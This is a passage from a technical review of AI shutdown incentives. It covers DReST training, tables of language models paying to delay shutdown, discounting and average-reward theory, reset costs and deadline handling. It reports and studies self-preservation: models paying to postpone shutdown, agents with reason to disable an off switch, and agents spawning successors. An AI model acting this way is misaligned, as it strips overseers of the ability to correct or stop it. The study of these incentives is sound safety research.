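Neutrality fell to about the level of a 79 to 21 split on new gridworlds. To the researchers' surprise, the DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary ones on these gridworlds, although they had been less useful on the training gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the DReST agents from fitting too closely to the training layouts.

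Designers may not know m, because the highest possible score is rarely clear in real tasks. Thornley and colleagues tested this by dropping m from the formula and varying the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough, but not if a longer run is worth hundreds of times as much as a short one.

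### Results in language models

The first version of the study by Cullen and colleagues also included a small language model. In October 2026 an update, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reported that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of that model's results. The researchers repeated the work with four larger models and randomised the order of the options. Each training question described a task, such as analysing a dataset, and let the model choose when it would be shut down and whether to deliver stronger or weaker work.

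On new types of task, the DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, while models fine-tuned with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06. The DReST models also almost always delivered the stronger work. The harder test used questions like the one about the legal case, in which the model could pay to make a later shutdown more likely. The models had not been trained on such questions. The researchers then added a version in which paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

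| Model | Paid, ordinary reward | Paid, DReST | Paid for a small gain, ordinary reward | Paid for a small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST moved all four models towards neutrality, but they are still far from it, since a neutral model would never give anything up to delay shutdown. More random answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the change, because randomness alone would push the rates towards 50 per cent, and two of the models fell below that on the small-gain test. The DReST models also still took the action at least 95 per cent of the time when it improved the quality of their work. These results are weak evidence about an agent that could really delay its own shutdown,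 because they come from single written choices about imaginary shutdowns.

POST also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create other agents to carry on its work, according to a reply to readers of *Towards shutdownable agents*. More training of this kind wouldn't close that gap. The reply also says that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide the attempt.

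### What neutrality costs in performance

Thorstad objects that agents trained this way give up too much. He compares them to someone who doesn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail for it, he is better off with the money. The mistake is to treat jail as fixed when paying makes it less likely. A neutral agent similarly tries to do as well as it can in a run of each length and ignores that it could have a longer run.

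In Thorstad's example, an agent's run lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button, and the agent can collect more coins in the five-step run. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a DReST agent presses it only half the time. Both get the maximum score for usefulness, because that measure compares each run only with others of the same length. If the longer run offered 100 coins and the shorter one 1, the DReST agent would average 50.5 coins and the ordinary agent 100.

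Thorstad points out that adding coins to the longer run can make the loss as large as one likes. This is true of the number of coins lost, but the proportion lost has a limit. With two lengths, a perfectly neutral and useful agent collects at least half as many coins as the best agent, and with k lengths, at least 1/k as many. The loss can still be heavy if an agent has many lengths to choose from.

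Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday notion. They chose it because rewarding the total number of coins would train agents to prefer longer runs, which is the preference they are trying to avoid. Their main reply is that deployed agents will face lotteries, where they won't need to choose lengths at random. They expect such agents to satisfy a stronger condition, Neutrality+. If two actions X and Y leave the same finite set of lengths possible, the agent chooses X whenever

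Σ_l u(X | l) > Σ_l u(Y | l)

where u(X | l) is the value of X given that the run has length l. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear. The agent therefore plans roughly as a person would who was certain that nothing she did could affect her chance of dying at any moment.

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ can still make long-term plans. Suppose one plan scores 3 if shutdown is early and 8 if it is late, while a slower plan scores 2 and 10. The scores add up to 11 and 12, so the agent chooses the slower plan and accepts a worse result if shutdown comes early. In theory, this answers the part of Thorstad's objection about random choice. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested how well agents that satisfy Neutrality+ perform by the everyday standard.

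They also reply to a different worry, that repeating each task many times will slow down training. In the gridworlds, DReST agents overtook ordinary agents on unseen layouts within 10 million steps. Language models trained under either reward, on the same questions and with the same settings, did nearly equally well at the tasks. This is good evidence that DReST requires little extra training on simple tasks, but it doesn't show what a neutral agent gives up after training.

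The parcel robot is an example. Suppose it is on its last unit of charge and its training counts a flat battery as shutdown. If it keeps working, it earns 1 point and stops, except for a 10 per cent chance that a caretaker plugs it in and it earns 7 points over ten steps. If it goes to the charger, it earns 6 points over ten steps, except for a 10 per cent chance that the charger fails after one step and it earns nothing. The expected value is 5.4 points for recharging and 1.6 for continuing to work. But continuing to work is better in a short run, by 1 point to 0, and in a long run, by 7 points to 6. The neutral robot therefore keeps working and will probably end up stranded in the corridor.

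The designer could avoid this by counting only a shutdown by the operators as the end of a run. A flat battery would then be an ordinary setback that the robot had reason to prevent. But the robot would have to learn to guard against every threat except a shutdown by its operators, and to distinguish such a shutdown from other threats in situations its training never covered.

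## How close to no discounting, and what average-reward agents do

Turner and colleagues' general proof that agents tend to avoid shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward, but designers usually train agents with a discount factor (γ), often around 0.99. Supporters of the far-sighted view take the proof as a guide to these agents, while a sceptic can reply that it describes a limit no discounting agent reaches. To settle this, we need to know how close γ must be to 1 before a discounting agent makes the same choices as an undiscounted one. We also need to know what an average-reward agent would do, which depends on whether shutdown is permanent and whether the agent can avoid it.

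### Policies that stay optimal as γ approaches 1

In 1962 the statistician David Blackwell proved that any decision process with finitely many states and actions has at least one policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy, called Blackwell optimal, also earns the highest possible average reward. But many policies with the highest average are not Blackwell optimal, because anything the agent gains or loses in a finite time doesn't affect the average.

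The proof compares policies two at a time. Each policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies either agree at every γ or cross finitely many times. Since there are finitely many policies, there is a last crossing before γ reaches 1, and the ranking never changes after it. As *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes, the range of discount factors therefore divides into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal policy.

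Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every policy that is optimal for a discounting agent is also Blackwell optimal. In one of their examples, an agent has three options, all of which lead in the end to a state that works like shutdown, where it stays for ever and earns nothing:

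- It can take 1 point at once and stop.
- It can run on, earn 6 points on the second step and lose 8 on the third, which is worth 6γ − 8γ².
- It can run on, earn 8/3 points on the second step and lose 16/9 on the third.

If γ is below 1/4, the agent takes the point and stops. Between 1/4 and 1/2, it keeps running to get the 6 points, because it discounts the later loss more heavily. Above 1/2, it again stops immediately. At exactly 3/4, the third option ties with stopping, so the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4, even though stopping is optimal from 1/2 upwards.

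Here a more patient agent can accept shutdown sooner than a less patient one, which never happens when every running step earns the same positive reward. Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that an agent's choice between two policies can reverse any number of times as γ rises, at any chosen values of γ. An agent that avoids shutdown at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.95 may therefore still accept it at 0.99.

### What the bounds imply for γ = 0.99

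Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor for any finite environment with rational rewards and probabilities. The bound is extremely conservative. For an environment with two states, probabilities in whole percentages, and rewards of at most 1 point in steps of 0.01, the bound is 1 − 4×10⁻³⁸. An agent relying on this bound would need an effective horizon of more than 10³⁷ steps to be sure that its discount factor exceeded the Blackwell discount factor.

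Later work has shortened this horizon a great deal. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) reduced the number of digits in it by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of states. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, then proved that an optimal policy is sure to be Blackwell optimal if

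1/(1−γ) > 1 + 4 W M^(n−1) B

Here n is the number of states, the rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, and M is the common denominator of the probabilities. B is the number of ways to choose ⌊(n+1)/2⌋ objects from n+1. For the same two-state environment, the required horizon falls from more than 10³⁷ steps to about 120,000.

The next table applies the formula to environments in which every reward is −1, 0 or 1.

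| Environment | Horizon above which the bound gives a guarantee |
|---|---|
| 5 states, no randomness | 81 steps |
| 10 states, no randomness | 1,849 steps |
| 3 states, whole-per-cent probabilities | 240,001 steps |
| 10 states, whole-per-cent probabilities | about 2 × 10²¹ steps |

An agent with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of 100 steps, which is long enough only for the environment in the first row. Adding a sixth state to that environment raises the required horizon to 141 steps. The requirement grows more slowly if there is no randomness and we require only the highest average reward, but an environment with 100 states would still need a horizon of about 670,000 steps.

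These bounds cover the worst case, and most environments could have much lower thresholds. But Allamigeon and colleagues also construct environments where the threshold is very high. In one with three states, the agent can do nothing and earn nothing, or give up 1 point to attempt to reach a permanent reward of 1 point per step. An attempt has to pass two stages, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and failing either stage returns the agent to the start. An average-reward agent keeps trying, because it will eventually succeed and its average will be 1 instead of 0. An agent with γ = 0.99 values each attempt at about 0.01 points, far less than the 1 point it would give up, so it never tries. It would try only if γ exceeded about 0.9999, and each additional stage would multiply the required horizon by about 100.

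At the other extreme, the parcel robot recharges whenever γ is above 0.738, and *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an example where a discounting agent chooses a worse loop of actions only if γ is below about 0.803. So γ = 0.99 is high enough in some environments and far too low in others, and we can tell which only by examining the environment. It is most likely to be too low when the route to safety is long and unlikely.

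Shuffling a reward function's values among the states doesn't change n, M or W, so a γ that satisfies the bound for one permutation satisfies it for all of them. At such a γ, every discounting agent in the comparison also maximises average reward, so the power-seeking theorem about average reward mostly carries over to these agents.

The exception is when two options have the same average reward. In the earlier example with one hub and one room, if the hub gives 0 points and the room and off each give 1, a discounting agent prefers off at every γ between 0 and 1, but an average-reward agent has no preference because off and the room tie. Such ties are likely when rewards take only a few values, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else.

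### What an average-reward agent pays to stay on

An agent that maximises average reward has quite different reasons to stay on depending on the kind of shutdown it faces. Suppose again that it earns 1 point for each step it runs and nothing while off.

An average-reward agent will give up any finite number of points to avoid permanent shutdown. Its average is 1 if it never shuts down and 0 if it eventually does. If it gives up C points once for permanent protection, its average over n steps is (n − C)/n, which approaches 1 as n grows, however large C is. It would do the same to remove a single one-in-a-million chance of permanent shutdown, because the protection raises its expected average from 0.999999 to 1.

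A loss of reward that recurs on every step does limit what the agent will give up, since it lowers the average. The agent would give up at most a millionth of a point per step to remove that one-in-a-million chance of shutdown, but anything less than the full point it earns per step to avoid a shutdown that was certain to happen eventually.

**Permanent shutdown that the agent can delay but not avoid.** Suppose the agent can reduce its chance of permanent shutdown from 1 per cent per step to 0.5 per cent, but no further. This raises its expected life from 100 steps to 200, but its average reward is 0 either way, because an endless period of zero reward follows any finite life. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer 200 steps to 100, or even 100 steps to immediate shutdown.

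Every real machine breaks eventually, so this is arguably the realistic case. Average reward, taken literally, then gives an agent no reason to survive. Turner and colleagues' result on shutdown avoids this difficulty because it concerns environments where a running agent can reach other permanent states.

A finer criterion restores the preference. The bias of a policy is the expected total of its rewards after subtracting the policy's average from each one:

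bias = E[Σ_t (r_t − g)]

where g is the average reward. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the policies with the highest average. In this case g is 0, so the bias is simply the expected total reward, which is 100 points at the higher hazard and 200 at the lower. A bias-optimal agent would pay up to 100 points to halve its hazard, while an agent with γ = 0.99 would pay only 16.6.

Allamigeon and colleagues place these criteria on a single scale. They replace γ with an interest rate, ρ = (1−γ)/γ, which falls to 0 as γ rises to 1. If we also discount the first reward by one step, as they do, an agent with hazard p has a value of

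1/(ρ+p) = 1/p − ρ/p² + …

for small ρ. With no hazard, its value is 1/ρ. Average reward compares policies only by the size of the 1/ρ term, which is missing whenever the agent has an unavoidable hazard. Bias optimality breaks ties with the constant term, 1/p. Further criteria use the later terms, and a Blackwell-optimal policy is at least as good as any other when we compare all of them in order. Bias can leave ties too. An agent that earns 1 point now and stops has the same average and the same bias as one that waits four steps, earns 1 point and then stops. The next term favours the one that earns its point sooner.

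**Temporary shutdown.** Now suppose the hazard is 1 per cent per step, but somebody restarts the agent after 10 steps off. It runs for 100 steps on average and is then off for 10, so its average reward is 100/110, or 0.909. In each outage it loses 10 steps of reward at that average rate, so its stake in avoiding shutdown now is 9.09 points. If the outage lasted 1,000 steps, the stake would be 90.9 points, and it would stay below 100 however long the outage was.

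The table compares the three kinds of shutdown for discounting agents.

| γ | Stake if shutdown is permanent and there is no further hazard | Stake if shutdown is permanent and a 1% hazard remains | Stake if the outage lasts 10 steps and a 1% hazard remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.17 | 6.15 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.25 | 8.73 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.05 |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | no limit | 100 | 9.09 |

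Greater patience raises the stake without limit only in the first column. In the last column, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.32 points, because an agent that already looks well past the outage gains little by looking further. Restarting an agent promptly can therefore keep its stake small even if it is very far-sighted.

An average-reward agent has only a small stake in one outage, but if it could prevent all future outages, its average reward would rise from 0.909 to 1. It would accept any finite one-time loss of reward to achieve that. An agent that would hardly bother to delay one restart could therefore still have a strong reason to disable its off switch permanently.

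### Putting a price on falling over

The second case arises when engineers train simulated robots to walk, where an episode normally ends when the robot falls. Hisaki and Ono (2024) point out in *RVI-SAC* that the agent in effect receives zero reward forever after an episode ends, so its average reward is zero. A robot that always falls eventually would therefore not learn from this objective to stay up longer.

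The usual remedy is to make the ending temporary. When the robot falls, the simulator puts it back on its feet, deducts a penalty called the reset cost, and lets it carry on. The designer has to choose the size of that penalty.

Suppose a robot can run or walk. Running earns 2 points per step but leads to a fall on 1 per cent of steps, while walking earns 1.5 points and leads to a fall on only 0.1 per cent. If the robot restarts at once after each fall, with a reset cost of C points, running averages 2 − 0.01C points per step and walking averages 1.5 − 0.001C. Running is better when C is below about 56, and walking is better above that. If C exceeds 1,500, the robot does best to stand still, assuming that standing earns nothing and never leads to a fall. The reset cost determines how much reward the robot gives up for safety, so it plays the same role as the value a designer assigns to being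 off.

In *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, Zhang and Ross (2021) adapted TRPO, a standard training algorithm, to maximise average reward. Their version, ATRPO, subtracts an estimate of the average from each reward and trains a neural network to predict the bias instead of the discounted value. They trained three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) for 10 million steps each, with a reset cost of 100. For comparison, they trained the original TRPO with the same reset cost and several discount factors. In the tests, a fall ended the run, and they deducted no reset cost.

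In Zhang and Ross's experiments, TRPO with its best discount factor did as well as ATRPO on HalfCheetah, the simplest of the three tasks. On Humanoid, the hardest, ATRPO's total reward was 50.1 per cent higher than TRPO's in test runs of up to 1,000 steps and 913 per cent higher in runs of up to 10,000. The trained Humanoid robot stayed upright for the full 10,000 steps in all ten ATRPO runs. In the ten TRPO runs, it stayed upright for between 108 and 4,806 steps, with a median of 452.5. In the best TRPO run, the robot was faster at first than with ATRPO, but its speed was much more erratic.

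This is direct evidence that agents trained on a long-run objective can learn to protect their ability to keep going. The TRPO agent had a γ of 0.95, a horizon of 20 steps, so it gave a fall 100 steps away less than 1 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. But the horizon may not explain the whole difference. Raising γ didn't reliably improve TRPO, and 0.95 was the best value for Humanoid. Zhang and Ross note that a larger γ can make the training signal noisier and slow learning. An agent trained with a higher γ may therefore not become as far-sighted as its objective implies.

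In Zhang and Ross's experiments, the size of the reset cost made little difference, though costs of 200 and 500 reduced performance on Humanoid, where it still stayed above that of TRPO. The size mattered more when Hisaki and Ono adapted soft actor-critic (SAC) to average reward. On Ant, a reset cost of 10 gave better results than costs of 0, 100, 250 or 500. The two studies used different algorithms, so a cost that suits one algorithm may not suit the other.

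Hisaki and Ono let training set the reset cost. The designer limits how often resets may occur, and the algorithm adjusts the cost to meet that limit. In the example of running and walking, a limit of one fall per 200 steps would lead to a cost of about 56, at which the robot does equally well running or walking and can mix the two. The limit doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten wouldn't require a new one. With this method, their algorithm performed competitively with SAC at various discount factors.

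*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) scores agents by average reward but trains them with discounting, partly because researchers understand the discounted algorithms better. It justifies this by citing Grand-Clément and Petrik's result that a γ close enough to 1 gives the highest average reward. The result is correct for optimal policies, but in most environments nobody has calculated how close to 1 γ must be.

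*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) finds that performance can depend significantly on which transition carries the reset penalty. A designer might attach the penalty to the step on which the robot falls or to the step that puts it back on its feet. Each fall incurs exactly one penalty either way, so a given policy earns the same average reward under both designs. The agent therefore has the same reason to stay upright, but it can learn to do so better under one design than the other.

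### The case against discounting in continuing tasks

Naik, Sutton and colleagues go further in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), arguing that discounting is the wrong objective for continuing tasks when an agent uses function approximation. With function approximation, the agent uses something compact, such as a neural network, to choose its actions instead of storing a separate choice for every state. A change that improves its behaviour in one state can therefore worsen it in another.

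An agent that can choose separately in every state always has a policy that is best from every state, but with function approximation there may be no such policy. Suppose the parcel robot's network can represent only two policies. The first is worth 10 points from the lobby and 4 from the mail room, while the second is worth 6 and 9. Neither is better from both places, so we can't choose between them by maximising discounted value until we decide how much weight to give each state.

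In a continuing task, a natural choice is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. But then the discount factor no longer matters. If we start the agent in a state drawn from its long-run pattern of visits, its expected reward on every step is its average reward, g. Its expected discounted return is therefore

g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1−γ)

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so policies rank in order of their average reward whatever the value of γ. Naik and colleagues conclude that researchers should maximise average reward directly.

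If they are right, lowering γ may be a less dependable way to weaken an agent's reason to stay on than the earlier formulas suggest. Under this objective, an agent with γ = 0.5 has as much reason to prevent recurring outages as one with γ = 0.999, because both should choose the policy with the higher average reward.

However, the argument depends on the weighting. If the designer instead scores every policy from the same starting state, the objective is definite and γ affects the ranking. The argument also doesn't help when every policy eventually leads to permanent shutdown, because all long-run visits are then to the off state and every policy scores zero.

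γ can still affect what an agent learns, because discounted algorithms use it to estimate how good each action is. In Zhang and Ross's experiments, the choice of γ made a clear difference to how well the robots performed. A designer who lowers γ in a continuing task may well get a more short-sighted agent, but that would result from how the algorithm learns. The objective averaged over the agent's own visits doesn't require it, so the designer would have to test for it.

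## Does a deadline remove the stake before the task is done?

If lowering γ doesn't reliably weaken an agent's reason to stay on, a designer could set a deadline instead. After the deadline, the agent has no reason to stay on, provided that its score is final and later work doesn't count. But operators may need to switch the agent off mid-task, before the deadline has removed that reason.

Two ten-step tasks are each worth 10 points in total. The parcel robot earns 1 point per step in the steady task and all 10 points at the last step in the lump-sum task. The table shows its stake at the start of each step, assuming that being off is worth 0.

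| Start of step | Steady, no discounting | Lump sum, no discounting | Steady, γ = 0.9 | Lump sum, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6.51 | 3.87 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 4.69 | 5.90 |
| 8 | 3 | 10 | 2.71 | 8.10 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| After the task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stake disappears only after the deadline passes. In the steady task, it shrinks as the end approaches. In the lump-sum task, the robot has as much to lose on the last step as on the first, or more if it discounts, because the payment is nearer. An agent that gets its reward on completion, such as a language model that scores only if it finishes a whole list of problems, therefore loses the most when it is interrupted late.

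The stake can rise even without discounting. If each of the ten steps has a 5 per cent chance of ruining the job, the lump-sum robot's stake rises from about 6 points at the start to 9.5 on the last step, because only one risky step remains. If instead each step subtracts 1 point and completion earns 20, the stake rises from 10 to 19, because only one deduction remains.

How much the robot would give up for protection also depends on when it decides. With γ = 0.9, a lump-sum robot that could protect itself only at the start would give up at most 3.87 points to prevent an interruption that was sure to happen on step 10. If it could still act on step 10, it would give up to 10 points.

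With no discounting and a 1 per cent hazard after each step, the lump-sum robot would give up 0.86 points at the start to remove the hazard, compared with 0.44 for the steady robot. A designer can therefore reduce the stake by rewarding each part of the work as the agent finishes it. This works better for a delivery round than for writing a computer program that is useless until it is complete.

### An agent that is never sure it has finished

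Bostrom gives a reason to think that an agent still has a stake in staying operational after it finishes its task. Suppose an agent is meant to make 32 paperclips and appears to have done so. It may have miscounted, or some of the clips may not meet the specification, so it can raise its expected score slightly by testing them, and then by testing them again. Bostrom uses the example to explain how a modest goal could lead an agent to acquire resources without limit, but it also applies to shutdown, because an agent that is off can't run tests or correct mistakes.

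If an agent doubts that its task succeeded, its stake in staying operational is the probability that the task has failed, times the chance that the agent would find and correct the failure, times the value of the task. A 1 per cent chance that a task worth 10 points has failed gives a stake of at most 0.1 points, which any larger penalty for continuing outweighs.

Repeated testing reduces the stake further. If each test has a 90% chance of revealing an existing failure, which the agent could then correct, the first test is worth 0.09 points. If the agent finds nothing wrong, the second test is worth about 0.009 points and the third about 0.0009. If each test deducts 0.01 points, the agent stops after one. If each deducts 0.001 points, it stops after two, and each further tenfold reduction in the deduction adds only one more test.

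Bostrom's argument applies only if continuing has no relevant downside for the agent. Many ordinary objectives include one, such as a charge for electricity or another job waiting. Resisting shutdown could also put the finished work at risk. If operators would cancel the robot's 10 points after catching it hiding, a chance of just over 1 per cent that they would catch it would outweigh a 1 per cent doubt.

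The argument holds when the objective leaves such costs out. Discounting doesn't add such a cost, because it reduces the gain from another test without making it zero or negative. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk by the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. The broom scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Even if it is 99.9 per cent sure the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to raise that figure, perhaps by adding water in case of a leak. It also has an incentive to prevent its own suspension if it expects suspension to lower its score.

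At that point the broom has at most 0.001 points to gain. It keeps going because its objective includes no penalty for adding another bucket. The talk's partial list of what the broom's owner cares about includes a loss of 10 points if the workshop floods. If the broom's objective included that loss, a bucket with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a flood wouldn't be worth adding. The residual-doubt argument is therefore a good reason to distrust objectives that ignore side effects, but a weak reason to expect every agent with a finished task to resist shutdown.

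Small doubts can also add up. Suppose an agent has finished 100 tasks worth 10 points each, thinks each one has a 1 per cent chance of having failed, and could still correct any failures. If its objective counts all of them, its stake is 10 points, as much as for one unfinished task. A designer who gives an agent a long series of tasks can avoid this by making each score final before the next task begins.

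Another remedy is to let the agent stop when it is sure enough. *Task goal*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes a broom that looks for any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of filling the cauldron at least 90 per cent full. Once it has carried out such a plan, it has no reason to do more, but the rule would also allow a plan that floods the workshop. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that an agent could meet a threshold by building a powerful second agent that pursues the goal without any limit.

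A threshold doesn't remove the stake halfway through the job either. If somebody switches the broom off while the cauldron is half full, the chance of filling it may fall well below 95 per cent, so the broom still has a reason to prevent the shutdown.

### Completion, clock times and lasting states

What ends the task determines how long doubt can matter. A goal can end when the work is done ("deliver these ten parcels"), end at a set time ("deliver as many parcels as you can by six o'clock"), or concern a lasting state of the world ("keep the mail room tidy").

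| Goal | Stake before the end | Stake after the end | What a one-hour pause costs an undiscounted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver these ten parcels | The value of the deliveries still to make | Any doubt it could still resolve | Nothing, if the parcels can wait |
| Deliver parcels until six | The deliveries possible before six | None | An hour's deliveries |
| Keep the mail room tidy | The tidiness that depends on the robot | The goal has no end | Any mess that builds up in that hour |

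A completion goal gives an undiscounted agent no reason to resist a pause, as long as somebody restarts it and its work is intact. But without a time limit, the agent could keep checking its work indefinitely. With a clock-time goal, a pause can use up the time the agent needs, but once the time is up, more checking can't change how many parcels it delivered by six.

The broom in *Task goal* has to fill the cauldron before one o'clock. Until then, it can keep adding buckets to make success slightly more likely, so the time limit alone doesn't prevent a flood. More water can't help after one o'clock, but an agent that doubts its clock could still have a stake. If the parcel robot thought there was a 1 per cent chance that its clock was fast and that it still had time to earn 2 points, its stake would be 0.02 points.

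A clock-time goal covers nothing after the deadline, so it gives the agent no reason to protect itself or anyone else from harm that comes later. *Task goal* points out that nothing in the broom's objective would stop it from destroying the world after one o'clock.

With a lasting-state goal, the stake depends on how quickly the state would decay without the agent. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for every hour the mail room is tidy, whether it is on or off, and discounts at γ = 0.99 per hour. If it can always keep the room tidy, running is worth 100 points. If the room has a 5 per cent chance each hour of becoming untidy for good while the robot is off, being off is worth 16.8 points, so the stake is 83.2. If the chance is only 0.1 per cent, the stake falls to 9.

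Benson-Tilsen and Soares study agents that care only about the final state of the world. In their simplest example, the world consists of bits, and the agent wants as many of them as possible to be 1. It can destroy one bit to get the energy to change another. If six of the ten bits it cares about are already 1, and it has the energy to change the rest, losing its ability to act would leave it 4 bits short of its goal. The stake falls as the work progresses, because bits already set to 1 stay that way without upkeep.

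However, the agent also uses up nearly all the bits in any region it doesn't care about if it has enough work to do elsewhere. Its objective doesn't include the time it takes or the damage it does along the way. The model represents death only crudely, as the loss of every action that has an effect.

Everyday instructions often don't specify the type of goal. "Tidy the mail room" could mean tidying it once, having it tidy by six, or keeping it tidy. The first two goals give a robot little or no reason to stay on once the room is tidy and six o'clock has passed, while the third gives it a reason to stay on for as long as people make a mess.

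### How training software represents a deadline

An agent can also learn to value time after a deadline because of how the training software handles the end of an episode. Many training programs keep an estimate V of each state's value. After each step, they adjust the estimate for the state the agent just left towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping.

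When an episode reaches its time limit, the program can do one of two things:

- **Treat the limit as a true end.** The target is r alone, so the agent learns that nothing of value follows.
- **Treat the limit as a cut-off.** The target is still r + γV(s′), so the agent learns to value the last state as if the task continued.

Suppose the parcel robot earns 1 point on every step, has γ = 0.99 and trains in episodes of 100 steps. Every step looks the same to it except for the time left. Its estimates settle at the following values.

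| Treatment of the limit | 100 steps left | 50 steps left | 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| True end, and the robot can see the time left | 63.4 | 39.5 | 1 |
| True end, and the robot can't see the time left | 50.25 | 50.25 | 50.25 |
| Cut-off | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The robot does the same work and earns the same rewards in all three cases, but if shutdown is worth 0, its estimated stake on the last step is 1, 50.25 or 100 points, depending on a detail of the code and on whether it can see a clock.

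The middle row shows why a hidden deadline isn't a good substitute for a visible one. A robot that can't see the time values the future as it would under a 1 per cent hazard, because each step seems to have a 1 per cent chance of being the last. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains that this apparent chance also depends on what the agent does. The chance of the episode ending in a particular state appears to be 1/T at each step if the agent spends all T steps there, and zero if it always leaves immediately.

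### What agents learned from the two treatments

If a task really ends at its time limit, Pardo and colleagues recommend treating the limit as a true end and letting the agent observe the time left. If the limit is only there to vary the agent's training experience, they recommend treating it as a cut-off.

In the simplest example, an agent chooses between staying put for no reward and jumping into a trap it can never leave. The jump earns 1 point, but every later step in the trap loses 1. The best policy is to wait and jump on the last step, because the losses would come after the deadline. An agent can learn this only if it can see the time. Otherwise, it does best to stay put.

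They then trained agents on a grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move lost 1 point, staying put was free, and episodes lasted at most three steps. The agents learned three different policies:

- With a true end and a visible clock, the agent went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed put.
- With a true end and no clock, it always headed for the nearest goal, even without enough time to reach it.
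- With a cut-off, it always headed for the more valuable goal, as it would with unlimited time.

The agent with the cut-off learned to head for that goal even when it started too far away to reach it in three steps. This is direct evidence that short training episodes don't by themselves make an agent plan only for short episodes.

Pardo and colleagues found the same difference in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When its episodes truly ended after 300 steps and it could see the time left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, in what they call a "photo finish". It would have fallen if the simulation had continued. When they instead treated the limit as a cut-off and trained it in episodes of only 200 steps, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

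In another task, an agent pushed a cube to a series of targets. It trained in episodes of 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target, and the researchers then tested it over 1,000 steps. The agent did far better when training treated the end of each episode as a cut-off than when it treated it as a true end, so the benefit wasn't limited to learning to stay upright.

A visible deadline also changes how much danger an agent will accept. Suppose a car in a driving task is queuing one place from the exit, and the only reward is 1 point for reaching the exit. At each step, the car can stay in line, with a 50 per cent chance of moving up, or overtake, with an 80 per cent chance of moving up, a 10 per cent chance of a crash that ends the episode, and a 10 per cent chance of staying where it is. With one step left, overtaking is better because it gives the car an 80 per cent chance of reaching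 the exit, compared with 50 per cent if it stays in line. With two steps left, staying in line first and then overtaking if necessary is better because it gives the car a 90 per cent chance, compared with 88 per cent if it overtakes immediately.

Pardo and colleagues found that an agent that could see the time learned to adjust its risks in this way, while agents that couldn't settled on different fixed mixes of safe and dangerous moves. An agent near its deadline may therefore care less about its survival but take greater risks to finish, which matters if one of those risks is defying its operators.

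Across 19 standard control tasks, agents that could see the time left performed significantly better and more stably. The advantage was clearest at γ = 1, where agents without a clock often failed badly. In a pole-balancing task, the agent with a clock learned that its remaining reward declined towards the end, while the one without a clock learned a single constant value. This matches the first two rows of the table above. But Pardo and colleagues note that even without a clock, other observations, such as how far a robot has travelled, can reveal roughly how much time is left.

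### "Terminated" and "truncated"

Gymnasium, a popular library that provides a standard interface for training environments, used to report the end of an episode with a single signal, "done". Since version 0.26 it has returned "terminated" when the task itself ends and "truncated" when the episode is cut off. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, the library's guide to the subject, says that a program should drop the next state's value only when the episode has terminated, and that dropping it whenever an episode is done is incorrect.

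Designers can add a time limit to an environment with TimeLimit, a tool that sends the truncated signal, according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit*. A designer who uses it and follows the guide will therefore train an agent that values the time after the limit. This suits a robot that should keep walking, but it is the wrong result if the designer wanted a short horizon for safety. To create a real deadline, the designer has to make the environment itself terminate and include the time left in what the agent observes.

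Other recent work follows the same convention. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes a library of fast training routines for graphics processors, sets the value to zero after termination and uses a supplied estimate after truncation. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* calls this distinction standard practice for off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored experience.

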